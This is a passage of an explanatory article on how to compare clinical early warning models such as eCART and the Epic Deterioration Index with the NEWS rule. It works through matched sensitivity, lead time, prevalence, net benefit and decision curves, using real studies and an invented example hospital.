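| NEWS, 7 | 51,491 (14.2%) | 11,238 (67.3%) | 8 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 46,682 (12.9%) | 12,711 (76.1%) | 11 hours |
| Rothman Index, 24 | 29,036 (8.0%) | 7,927 (47.5%) | 0 hours |
| EDI, 54 | 37,996 (10.5%) | 8,967 (53.7%) | 1 hour |

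At the lower threshold, eCART alerted staff in 41,540 fewer stays than NEWS and caught 66 fewer deteriorations. Its sensitivity by stay therefore nearly matched NEWS's, while its specificity was about 83%, compared with 71% for NEWS. The gap is similar at the invented hospital, where specificity is 82% for the model and 70% for the rule.

The 66 missed deteriorations explain very little of this gain. Lowering eCART's threshold from 97 to 94 added about 21 alerted stays for each extra deterioration caught. At that rate, catching another 66 would add about 1,400 alerted stays. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because each extra catch requires more alerts as the threshold falls, but most of the 41,540 gain would remain.

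At the higher threshold, eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and alerted staff in 4,809 fewer stays. It flagged a slightly larger share of individual scores than NEWS (2.0% against 1.8%), so its flags must have been concentrated on fewer patients.

The Rothman Index shows that two scores with nearly equal sensitivity by observation can differ widely by stay. At a threshold of 41, its sensitivity by observation was within half a percentage point of that of NEWS, but by stay it caught 70.7% of deteriorations, against 84.2% for NEWS. It flagged more observations than NEWS but far fewer patients. The published percentages imply that patients it flagged at least once spent roughly 39% of their time on the ward in the flagged range, compared with 19% for NEWS.

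Most of that 13.5-point shortfall arises because the scores were compared at different alert rates, with the Rothman Index alerting staff in 39,014 fewer stays than NEWS. Linear interpolation between the NEWS triggers of 5 and 7 suggests that NEWS would catch about 74% of deteriorations if it alerted in the same share of stays as the Rothman Index. The Rothman Index would then be about 3 points behind. eCART alerted in slightly fewer stays than the Rothman Index and caught 84% of deteriorations.

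A hospital whose staff respond once per patient should therefore match the scores by stay from the start. Matching by observation is more useful if every high reading triggers a new response.

### Later warnings at the same sensitivity

eCART's median lead time at the lower threshold was 9 hours shorter than that of NEWS, even though the two caught nearly the same number of deteriorations. The researchers measured lead time from the first alert to the deterioration and counted missed events as 0 hours. Both scores missed about 16%, so the zeros can't account for the difference.

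The likely reason is that NEWS raised nearly twice as many flags. A score that often exceeds its threshold is more likely to do so early in the stay, whether or not the patient is already in danger. Flagging every patient on arrival would give the longest possible lead times. A quarter of the lead times for NEWS were 110 hours or longer, and an alert more than four days before a move to intensive care may have had little connection to it.

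Some of the lost time could still matter. Edelson and colleagues cite evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within 4 to 6 hours of meeting criteria for deterioration. A median lead time of 22 hours leaves plenty of time for that, but a quarter of all deteriorations, including the missed ones, had a lead time of 2 hours or less with eCART and 4 hours or less with NEWS. When the warning is that short, even a small delay could use up the time available for treatment.

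The Wigan study showed a similar pattern. Joshi and colleagues report that 82% of their model's red alerts came within 24 hours of the deterioration, compared with 43% of alerts from NEWS2 at 7 or more. They present this as better timing, and staff can more easily connect an alert with a real problem when it comes close to the event. But it could also mean that some patients got less warning. The red threshold was also much stricter than the model threshold matched to NEWS2.

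Counting missed events as 0 hours can also mislead in the other direction, by making a score's warnings look later than they were. At its higher threshold, the Rothman Index missed 52.5% of deteriorations, so its median lead time had to be 0 hours. But its upper quartile was 42 hours, which is close to the median for the events it caught, so its warnings typically came almost two days ahead. At the higher threshold, eCART's median lead time was 11 hours and NEWS's was 8, partly because eCART caught more events.

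One solution is to count an event as found only if the flag leaves enough time to act, and to match on that stricter sensitivity. Suppose the invented hospital needs 4 hours to act. Of the 400 cases that each system finds at matched sensitivity, the rule flags 380 in time and the model 340. Lowering the model's threshold until it finds 450 cases would raise the number flagged in time to 390. To reach 380, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 27.6%, or 2,622 false alarms. The rule has 2,850, so the model would produce 228 fewer false alarms than the rule, down from 1,140 fewer.

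The hospital should choose the time limit before matching, because *Early Warning Systems (2019)* points out that PPV and other measures can change with the prediction period. The hospital could also match on the number of patients alerted, then compare detections and lead time. That match would lower eCART's threshold, so its first alerts would come earlier or at the same time. Edelson and colleagues don't report lead time at that setting.

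The delay also varies between hospitals. In Churpek and colleagues' 21 hospitals, the median lead time was 16 hours for eCART at a threshold of 93 and 17 hours for NEWS at 5. eCART was 2 points more sensitive than NEWS there, which may have slightly increased its lead time. Its PPV was 9.0% against 5.4%, so it still gave fewer false alarms, with a median warning only one hour shorter. The 21 hospitals include some in Connecticut and probably overlap with the Yale group, so the study is not a fully separate confirmation.

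### Models that lost to a rule

The EDI did worse than NEWS by every measure of accuracy at Yale. At the lower threshold, it alerted staff in 6,170 more stays than NEWS but caught 370 fewer deteriorations. Its AUROC was lower than that of NEWS at all seven hospitals.

The EDI did not do unusually badly here. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled seven studies in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and found an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own reports, though the Yale hospitals supplied about two-thirds of the pooled patients. A model can perform about as well as its developer says and still do worse than a free rule that nurses can add up by hand. Regulatory clearance doesn't guarantee that a model will beat such a rule either, since the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the Rothman Index as well as eCART.

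In earlier studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, however, the EDI appeared to do better than NEWS. Edelson and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's definition of deterioration may have helped the EDI because it included calls to the rapid response team, and staff who could see a high EDI may have been more likely to call. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the Michigan result. Performance also varied widely between the hospitals in the pooled analysis, and Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital test Epic's tools on its own patients.

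Even a powerful learning algorithm can do worse than a hand-written score. Joshi and colleagues first tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a gradient-boosting method like eCART's. All three did worse than NEWS2 on their data, and only a survival model, which estimates how soon an event will happen, did better. They had fewer than 33,000 patients for training, while eCART's developers had more than 900,000 admissions.

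Hospitals may still benefit from a response programme built around a weaker score. News12 New York (2026) reports that mortality among high-risk patients at RWJBarnabas fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after its hospitals linked the EDI to automatic calls to rapid response teams. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* credits staff education and the response teams as well as the score. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether the programme would have done as well with NEWS.

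### Possible sources of bias

The researchers calculated eCART and the three rules from stored records, but used the EDI and Rothman values that the hospitals' systems had produced at the time. Stored records can contain corrections and backdated vital signs that a live system never had. Churpek and colleagues found that eCART's AUROC across 162,335 stays was 0.825 when calculated afterwards and 0.817 when calculated live. A difference of that size would explain less than half of the 0.021 by which the EDI trailed NEWS at Yale, and only a small part of the 0.087 by which it trailed eCART.

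Staff could also see the EDI and Rothman scores, which could have biased the results in either direction. A flag would count as a false alarm if it helped staff prevent a deterioration, but as a success if it led them to move a patient to intensive care sooner. The EDI's AUROC was 0.012 to 0.031 below that of NEWS at the four hospitals that sent mobile alerts to rapid response nurses, and 0.012 to 0.057 below at the three that did not. These differences give no clear sign that the alerts caused the EDI's poor result.

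The outcome suited eCART, because its developers had trained it to predict the same combination of intensive care transfers and ward deaths. Some of those events were probably expected, since the study included patients receiving palliative care, and an alert before an expected death gives staff little to act on. The researchers also couldn't tell how often an alert gave staff new information. This affects all six scores, but a model that uses nurses' records and blood tests may be more likely to pick up concerns that staff already have.

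Edelson and colleagues disclose that two of them had a financial interest in eCART, the winning score. Edelson owned shares in AgileMD, the company behind it, and both Edelson and Churpek received royalties from the eCART patent. The National Institutes of Health funded the study, and the paper reports results for every score tested. The financial interest is still a good reason to want an unconnected team to repeat the study, especially as Edelson and Churpek also led the larger eCART study. This concern applies less to the comparison of NEWS with the EDI, since neither score is theirs, although a poor result for the EDI also helps eCART as a competitor.

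## Reading the gain: false alarms, cases found and net benefit

If specificity rises by 12 percentage points, a hospital can estimate how many fewer patients its staff will have to see by multiplying that gain by the number of patients without the condition. The hospital also has to decide how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed case.

### From percentage points to patients

At the invented hospital, the model raises 1,140 fewer false alarms than the rules at matched sensitivity (12% of the 9,500 patients without the condition), or finds 50 more cases at matched specificity (10% of the 500 patients with it).

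| | Cases found | False alarms | PPV | Flagged patients per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 400 | 2,850 | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| Model, matched sensitivity | 400 | 1,710 | 19.0% | 5.3 |
| Model, matched specificity | 450 | 2,850 | 13.6% | 7.3 |

If a doctor spends 20 minutes with each flagged patient, avoiding 1,140 false alarms at matched sensitivity saves 380 hours. At matched specificity, doctors spend about 17 more hours, all of it on patients who have the condition. *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (2026) plots the number of alerts at each threshold alongside PPV and sensitivity, and suggests that hospitals consider staff capacity when they choose a tool or set its threshold.

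The hospital can't add the two gains together. To find 50 more cases and also raise 1,140 fewer false alarms, the invented model would need a sensitivity of 90% at a false-positive rate of 18%, but its sensitivity at that rate is only 80%. The hospital has to choose one threshold, and a threshold between the two matched thresholds gives part of each gain. A paper that reports its model as "12 points more specific and 10 points more sensitive" than a rule may be describing the model at two different thresholds.

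### Prevalence and denominators

Suppose another hospital has the same sensitivities and specificities, but only 1% of its patients have the condition.

| Per 10,000 patients | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found by either system at matched sensitivity | 400 | 80 |
| False alarms, rule | 2,850 | 2,970 |
| False alarms, model | 1,710 | 1,782 |
| PPV, rule | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| PPV, model | 19.0% | 4.3% |
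| Extra cases at matched specificity | 50 | 10 |

The reduction in false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone in both hospitals is free of the condition. The number of extra cases found falls by four-fifths. At 1% prevalence, about 96 of every 100 flags from the better system are still false. *Artificial Intelligence-powered tiered early warning framework addressing high false alarm rates* (2026) describes this problem for deaths in hospital, which often occur in fewer than 5% of patients admitted from the emergency department, so even accurate models have a low PPV.

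A gain in the odds that a flag is real (true positives divided by false positives) is easier to apply to another hospital than a gain in PPV. At matched sensitivity, cutting the false-positive rate from 30% to 18% multiplies those odds by 30 ÷ 18, or 1.67, at any prevalence. PPV rises by nearly the same factor when few flags are real, but only from 73% to 82% when half of all patients have the condition.

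The size of an improvement also depends on the denominator. The invented model's false-positive rate is 12 points lower than the rule's, a 40% relative reduction in false alarms, and the ward's nurses would see 35% fewer alarms in total. But the share of alarms that are false falls by only 7 points, from 88% to 81%. Authors sometimes call either measure the "false alarm rate", so a reader has to check whether the denominator is all alarms or only patients without the condition.

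A relative reduction does not show the starting rate. A model that lowered a false-positive rate from 3% to 1.8% would also cut false alarms by 40%, but it would prevent only 114 at the invented hospital instead of 1,140. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, gives a similar example with risks. One test divides patients into groups with risks of 12% and 8%, and another into groups with risks of 0.012% and 0.008%. The relative risk is 1.5 for both tests, but the difference in risk is a thousand times larger with the first.

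*A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026), a Swedish study of 3.5 million people aged 50 or over, compares a model with the usual approach of looking for people who have recently broken a bone. It shows how much a model's apparent performance can depend on the choice of figures.

| Hip fracture within two years | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Recent fracture | 12% | 98% |
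| Model | 84% | 79% |

The abstract reports that the model identified "nearly seven times more persons at risk" with a "limited reduction in specificity". With that reduction, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 21%, about a tenfold increase in false alarms.

About 4% of the people in the study broke a hip during eight to eleven years of follow-up, which suggests a two-year risk of roughly 1%. At that risk, the model would find 72 more fractures per 10,000 people and raise about 1,880 more false alarms, or 26 for each extra fracture. That could be worthwhile if the next step is a cheap bone scan. This comparison isn't matched, but if the model's scores followed normal curves of equal width in people with and without a fracture, its sensitivity at 98% specificity would be about 35% to 40%. By that rough estimate, it would find about three times as many cases as the recent-fracture rule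 for the same number of false alarms. The researchers propose using the model alongside the existing approach, so the extra cases it finds are more relevant than the matched comparison.

### Net benefit

To decide whether 1,140 fewer false alarms are worth more than 50 extra cases found, the hospital needs to know how many false alarms matter as much as one case. Net benefit, the measure plotted in decision curve analysis, includes this ratio. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals and tests for net benefit, dates the method to 2006.

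The exchange rate comes from the risk at which a clinician would start to act. Suppose that acting on a patient who has the condition does an amount of good B, compared with leaving that patient alone, and that acting on a patient without it does an amount of harm H. For a patient whose risk is p, acting is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The threshold probability, written t, is the risk at which the two sides are equal, so

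H ÷ B = t ÷ (1 − t)

A clinician who would act at a risk of 10% or more therefore treats a false alarm as one-ninth as bad as finding a case is good, and would accept up to nine false alarms to find one case. With N patients assessed,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold probability of 10%, the invented rule has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.285 ÷ 9, or 8.3 per 1,000 patients. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everybody has a net benefit of −55.6 per 1,000. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the formula includes missed cases and true negatives indirectly, through B and H. B is the advantage of finding a case over missing it, and H is the harm of a false alarm compared with correctly not flagging the patient.

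Writing π for prevalence gives the same formula in terms of the operating point:

net benefit = π × sensitivity − (1 − π) × false-positive rate × t ÷ (1 − t)

At matched sensitivity, the first term is the same for both systems and cancels out. The gain from the model is then

(1 − π) × fall in false-positive rate × t ÷ (1 − t)

At matched specificity, the second term cancels instead, and the gain is π times the rise in sensitivity. With a threshold probability of 10%, the invented model gains 0.95 × 0.12 ÷ 9, or 12.7 per 1,000 patients, at matched sensitivity. At matched specificity, it gains 0.05 × 0.10, or 5 per 1,000, at any threshold probability.

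The two gains are equal at a threshold probability t of about 4.2%, where t ÷ (1 − t) equals 0.005 ÷ 0.114. One found case is then worth about 23 false alarms, which is also the ratio of extra false alarms to extra cases found between the model's two matched thresholds (1,140 ÷ 50). The next table also includes the threshold the developers originally offered, which gave 350 found cases and 1,140 false alarms.

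| Threshold probability | False alarms worth one case | Gain at matched sensitivity | Gain at matched specificity | Gain at developers' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 2.3 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| 4.2% | 23 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 6% | 16 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 9 | 12.7 | 5.0 | 14.0 |

All gains are per 1,000 patients, compared with the rule. The developers' threshold avoids about 34 false alarms for each extra case it misses, so its net benefit is higher than the rule's at any threshold probability above 2.8%. At a threshold probability of 10%, its net benefit is also slightly higher than that of the matched-sensitivity setting, so the rule's sensitivity is not necessarily the best one for the model.

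Van Calster and colleagues also object to minimum targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity", which they consider to have no basis in decision analysis. The same target can imply very different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms, depending on prevalence. Of the invented model's four thresholds, the one with 80% sensitivity is best only if finding a case is worth between 11 and 23 false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, it would be best only if finding a case were worth between 59 and 119.

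A system has a higher net benefit than flagging nobody only if its PPV is higher than the threshold probability. The rule is therefore worth using up to a threshold probability of 12.3%, and the model at matched sensitivity up to 19.0%. At 15%, the hospital would do better to stop using the rule, but the model would still be useful. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) uses PPV and calibration to explain the shape of decision curves.

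### How decision curves differ from a match

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, t, usually with lines for flagging everybody and flagging nobody. The threshold probability determines both the weight given to false alarms and which patients the model flags, namely those whose estimated risk is at least t. The model's operating point therefore changes along the curve, while that of a rule with one cut-off stays fixed. The difference in net benefit between the model and the rule can be larger than it is when they are matched on either sensitivity or specificity, as it was with the developers' threshold.

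This works only if the estimated risks are about right. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, on 894 women awaiting surgery, and 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. If finding one cancer is worth nine unnecessary major operations, surgeons should use a threshold of 10%. On these women, a threshold of 6% led to the least total harm from missed cancers and unnecessary operations, because many women whose predicted risk was 6% to 10% were actually at higher risk than that.

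A matched comparison avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of patients. Dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave the matched result unchanged but would badly distort the decision curve. But a model can win a matched comparison even if its risk estimates are badly wrong, so a hospital that plans to show those estimates to doctors has to check them separately.

*Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. One had the higher AUROC, at 0.67 against 0.61, but its risk estimates were somewhat miscalibrated. A clinician could not choose between the models from AUROC or calibration alone, but net benefit reflects both.

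A gain in net benefit needs a confidence interval like any other estimate. At the invented model's frozen threshold and a threshold probability of 10%, a case that only the model finds counts as 1, and a case that only the rule finds counts as −1. A false alarm that only the model raises counts as −1/9, and one that only the rule raises counts as 1/9. Patients on whom the two systems agree count as 0. Averaging over all 10,000 patients gives the gain of 12.7 per 1,000, with a 95% interval of 10.3 to 15.0. This interval needs no correction for an inexact match, because net benefit already subtracts any cases the model loses.

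### A small gain in a rare outcome

A Danish study found that a machine-learning model had almost no advantage over NEWS in net benefit. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint from October 2025, covers 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023. The outcome was death within 24 hours. The model, XGB-EWS, used vital signs, age, sex, laboratory results and a numerical summary of each patient's medical history. The researchers also tested two simpler rules. NEWS-Light leaves out blood pressure and temperature, and DEWS adds age and sex to NEWS-Light.

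| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| XGB-EWS | 0.932 |
| DEWS | 0.908 |
| NEWS | 0.902 |
| NEWS-Light | 0.879 |

The researchers used propensity weighting to account for patients whom treatment may have saved. This method generally gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, so that the results come closer to what would have happened without treatment. It depends on the records containing the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others.

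The net benefit of XGB-EWS was higher than that of NEWS by at most 1.8 per 10,000 patients. The version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 included slightly fewer admissions. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) gives the maximum gain in that version as 1.9 per 10,000 overall, 0.9 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

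The preprint calls the 1.8 "additional correct mortality identifications", but it is not necessarily a count of extra deaths identified. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* explains that a gain in net benefit can mean more true positives with the same number of false positives (matched specificity), or fewer false positives with the same number of true positives (matched sensitivity). At a threshold probability of 1%, a gain of 1.8 per 10,000 is equivalent to 178 fewer false alarms, so the model could achieve it without identifying any more deaths. If the invented hospital's gain of 12.7 per 1,000 at matched sensitivity were read as additional cases found, it would mean 127 per 10,000 patients, although the rule misses only 100.

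Whether the gain is large also depends on the number of deaths. Net benefit can't exceed the prevalence, which a perfect system would reach by finding every case and raising no false alarms. If 20 in every 10,000 Danish patients died within 24 hours, a perfect system would have a net benefit of 20 per 10,000, and a gain of 1.8 would be 9% of that. If 100 died, it would be less than 2%. The preprint's abstract doesn't give the death rate next to the gain, so readers can't tell from those figures alone whether the model captured a small or a moderate share of the possible benefit.

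When a condition is common, by contrast, a model's net benefit can look large even if it is barely better than treating everyone. ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44 at a threshold of 10%, where the maximum was 0.49. Giving all the women major surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer.

Some researchers divide net benefit by prevalence to get a standardized version with a maximum of 1. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* describes a version of NEWS adjusted for age and sex, which had a standardized net benefit of 5% to 15% for predicting death among emergency patients. Since 2.4% of the patients died in hospital, the absolute net benefit was 12 to 36 per 10,000 patients. Van Calster and colleagues note that decision scientists object to standardizing because prevalence contributes to a model's usefulness. A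 hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs the absolute figure, but the standardized one is more helpful for comparing studies of different outcomes, as long as the paper reports both.

The differences between the Danish risk groups also arise partly because the gain is measured per patient rather than per death. Suppose 0.1% of low-risk patients and 10% of high-risk patients die, and a model's net gain is 5% of the deaths in each group. The gain would be 0.5 per 10,000 patients in the low-risk group and 50 per 10,000 in the high-risk group, even though the model did equally well in both.

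Most of the overall gain may also come from the high-risk patients, those with a NEWS of 7 or more. At the threshold probability where their gain was 78.1, the gain across all patients was at most 1.9. Unless the model did worse than NEWS among the other patients at that threshold, the high-risk patients made up at most 2.4% of all patients. If they made up 2%, they would account for 1.6 of the 1.9.

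Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. The figures support this as a way to make more net identifications per patient assessed. Each net identification requires running the model on about 5,300 patients from the whole cohort, but on only 128 patients with a NEWS of 7 or more. This difference matters if each assessment requires extra blood tests or staff time. If the model runs automatically on data the hospital already collects, assessing the other patients takes little extra work, and the better argument for excluding them would be that their alerts do more harm than good.

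The study makes a stronger case for simplifying NEWS than for replacing it, at least for patients who are not very ill. The loss from leaving out blood pressure and temperature was at most 1.7 per 10,000 overall, and the study estimates that doing so would save about three minutes per patient encounter, equivalent to 98 full-time posts a year. The loss was only 0.1 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, but 60.2 among those at 7 or more, so a hospital would want to keep the full set of measurements for the higher-scoring group.

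These results don't contradict Edelson and colleagues' study of six scores at Yale. The same calculation applied to their results by stay, with a threshold probability of 10%, gives eCART a gain over NEWS of about 125 per 10,000 stays. Their outcome included moves to intensive care and occurred in 4.6% of stays, so the potential benefit was much larger than for death in the next 24 hours.

### Manski's objection to sensitivity and specificity

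Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, argues that sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions. A doctor sees a test result and wants to know whether the patient is ill, but sensitivity is the chance of a positive result in a patient already known to be ill. Manski also knows of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs treatment. On this view, doctors need PPV and negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition.

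Manski suggests that researchers prefer sensitivity and specificity because these measures are easier to estimate. To estimate PPV directly, researchers need test results and true diagnoses from a representative group of patients, and true diagnoses are often hard to get. They can estimate sensitivity and specificity in special groups whose diagnosis is known, then assume the same values hold elsewhere.

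The objection applies even when the match is exact. Suppose clinicians at the hospital with a prevalence of 1% have a threshold probability of 10%. At matched sensitivity, the model's net benefit is 13.2 per 1,000 higher than the rule's. But both are negative, at −11.8 per 1,000 for the model and −25 for the rule, so the hospital would do better to use neither. The model's PPV of 4.3% shows this because it is below the 10% threshold. Its sensitivity and specificity don't, since they are the same as at the original hospital.

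If two systems find the same number of cases and one raises fewer false alarms, that system is better at any prevalence below 100%, as long as false alarms do some harm. The hospital still needs the prevalence and the harms to work out how much better it is and whether it is worth using. Manski accepts that PPV can be calculated from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and the threshold probability accounts for the harms. Manski's formula for choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively leads to the same threshold. In one of its two main versions, the threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

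Manski also recommends calculating PPV over the whole plausible range of prevalence, which is often uncertain. If the invented hospital knew only that its prevalence was between 1% and 5%, the rule's PPV would be between 2.6% and 12.3%, and the model's between 4.3% and 19.0%. These ranges overlap, but the model's PPV is higher at any given prevalence. With a threshold probability of 10%, the uncertainty hardly affects the gain in net benefit at matched sensitivity, which would be between 12.7 and 13.2 per 1,000. The gain at matched specificity would be between 1 and 5 per 1,000. A hospital that tests both systems on a complete group of its own patients can count the cases directly, which removes most of this uncertainty.

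Part of the objection remains after the conversion, because PPV is an average over everyone flagged and a doctor treats one patient at a time. A model might give the same flag to two patients with estimated risks of 11% and 80%, who need different care. A flag may be enough for a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside, but a doctor choosing a treatment should see the risk estimate as well.

### Current guidance and criticism of net benefit

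The main current guidance allows sensitivity and specificity only as a descriptive addition to the essential measures. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, and the journal version of their work, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends four things for every evaluation: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the estimated risks in patients with and without the outcome.

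Sensitivity at a fixed risk threshold is an "improper" measure, meaning that a model with wrong risk estimates can score better than one with correct estimates. A developer can raise a model's sensitivity at a 10% threshold by inflating every risk estimate. This doesn't work in a matched comparison, because the threshold rises with the estimates to keep the false-positive rate fixed. No ranking of patients can achieve a higher sensitivity at that rate than the ranking by true risk. Comparing models at a matched false-positive rate is therefore sounder than comparing unmatched sensitivities, but it can't replace the calibration plot or the decision curve.

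One criticism of net benefit is that its scale changes with the threshold probability, t. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), which compares decision curves with cost curves, notes that correctly classifying a case is always worth 1, while correctly classifying a patient without the condition is worth t ÷ (1 − t), which grows as t rises. With the same patients, the invented model's gain at matched sensitivity rises from 6 per 1,000 at a threshold probability of 5% to 28.5 per 1,000 at 20%. Heights at different thresholds on a decision curve are therefore not directly comparable, and a "maximum gain" across the curve may come from a threshold probability that few clinicians would choose.

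Cost curves deal with this by making the two weights add up to 1. A false alarm has weight t and a missed case has weight 1 − t, and the curve shows the average weighted error per patient. At any single threshold probability, this average equals (1 − t) × (prevalence − net benefit), so cost curves and net benefit rank the rule and the model in the same order. The choice between the two methods affects how the plot looks and how readers compare its parts, but not which system a hospital with a settled threshold probability should buy.

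Choosing a threshold probability is harder. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced values from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting at most 19 and 1.5 unnecessary major operations per cancer found. Reporting net benefit over a range lets readers use their own value, but if the curves cross inside the range, a hospital may still not know which method to choose.

Net benefit also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. On a ward, the thirtieth false alarm of a shift could do more harm than the third, because tired staff may respond more slowly to the next real alarm. If so, the formula undervalues a model that reduces a heavy load of alarms and overvalues one that adds to it. The formula also doesn't account for a fixed limit on staff. If the team can see only 2,500 of every 10,000 patients, it can't see all 3,250 the rule flags, and some of the 400 true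 cases among them would get no visit.

Statisticians also disagree about confidence intervals for net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues recommend intervals for other measures but describe their use for clinical utility as under debate. Manski objects to basing medical decisions on significance tests because the tests ignore how much patients lose from each kind of mistake and put the burden of proof on the new option. By that reasoning, a hospital should lean towards whichever system has the higher estimated net benefit, even if the interval for the difference includes zero. That makes sense when the two cost the same to run. But a hospital that already has a working rule would have to pay for the model, retrain staff and maintain the software, so it has good reason to ask for a gain large and certain enough to justify those costs.

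## When the comparison favours the model

In the invented example, the model raises 1,140 fewer false alarms than the rule while finding the same number of cases. Some of that gain may come from information or flexibility that the rule lacks, and the hospital would keep that part after switching to the model. But some may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. For example, re-tuning the rule to local patients might close part of the gap at much lower cost.

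### Advantages the hospital would keep

The model's most obvious lasting advantage is that it can use more information. Joshi and colleagues point out that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. *Prognostic Value of the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index (SII) for short-term clinical outcomes* reports that NEWS2 alone predicted hospital admission with an AUROC of 0.717 in 6,739 emergency patients. Adding an index calculated from blood cell counts raised this to 0.758, and adding age and sex as well raised it to 0.782. The researchers used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fitted weight and adds up the results, so none of the gain came from a complex algorithm. The gain might be smaller for predicting deterioration, because doctors probably consider age and blood results when deciding whom to admit.

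A model can also use changes over time. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) gives the example of a heart rate of 100, which may be more worrying if it was 70 four hours earlier than if it has been steady. NEWS gives 1 point in both cases. But a hand-written rule can also use a trend by requiring a value to be rising, as in the ketoacidosis simulation described below.

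Interactions between inputs are harder to write by hand. NEWS gives 2 points for a breathing rate of 22, whatever the patient's other readings. A model can learn that the same rate is more dangerous with a particular blood pressure or temperature. NEWS has seven inputs, which make 21 pairs, too many for a bedside chart.

Free text, such as a triage nurse's description of a patient, can contain information found nowhere else in the record. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with several models, including language models that read triage notes, on 174,393 emergency admissions in Salford, England. The outcome, death or admission to critical care within 24 hours, occurred in about 5% of admissions. NEWS with a trigger of 5 had a sensitivity of 32%. At that sensitivity, the model with all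 the inputs had a PPV of 85%, compared with 18% for NEWS. In 10,000 admissions, each would correctly flag about 160 patients, with about 28 false alarms for the model and 730 for NEWS.

A gain that large is a reason to look closely at the inputs, which included the main diagnosis and the admitting specialty. Watson and colleagues meant to use only information available at admission. But hospitals may finalize diagnosis codes much later, and the specialty could reveal that staff had already decided the patient needed critical care.

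Their results for smaller sets of inputs help answer this question. The measure is average precision, the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, so random flagging scores about the prevalence. A language model given only the triage notes, presenting complaint and demographic details reached 0.55, against 0.12 for NEWS. That model had no diagnosis field, so the value of the notes doesn't depend on when the hospital recorded the diagnosis. Adding the diagnosis, vital signs and some blood tests raised average precision to 0.92. A hospital should check the timing of the diagnosis before relying on that rise.

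The model's last lasting advantage is that the hospital can move its threshold. This lets the hospital adjust the number of alerts to its staffing, though it doesn't make the model better at telling patients apart. If the invented hospital's team can see only 2,500 of every 10,000 patients, the hospital can set the threshold so that the model flags exactly that many, while the rule would still flag 3,250. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examines this kind of choice at NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system that triggers sepsis alerts with SIRS criteria and was considering the Epic Sepsis Model. In that analysis, thresholds chosen without regard to staff capacity were not the best ones, and when capacity was limited, an algorithm with a higher AUROC could do less good than one with a lower AUROC, even with each at its best threshold. A movable threshold is therefore most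 useful to a hospital that knows how many alerts its staff can answer.

### Advantages that come from the comparison

Researchers often tune the model but not the rule. *SepsisLens* (2026), a study of early sepsis warning, trained every learned model on the same patients and chose each model's threshold on validation data. It used NEWS, MEWS, qSOFA and SIRS as fixed rules, calculated from whichever of their variables were available. All four had AUROCs below 0.61 in every cohort, well below those of the learned models. Without re-tuned versions of the rules, a reader can't tell how much of the gap came from local fitting.

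A single setting can greatly change how well a rule performs. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) includes simple threshold rules that are silenced for a fixed time after each alert. The researchers compared four silent periods on validation data by F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. The score was 10.5% with 2 hours of silence and 34.3% with 12 hours, so fixing the period at 2 hours would have made the rules look less than a third as good. Twelve hours was the longest period they tried, and a longer one might have done better still.

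The same study includes another set of rules with 40 branches, which the researchers drew from nine clinical guidelines and fixed before testing. Only seven branches produced an alert. One reason may be that the program treated any condition it couldn't find in the structured data as unknown. A doctor applying the same guidelines at the bedside could often have filled in the missing facts.

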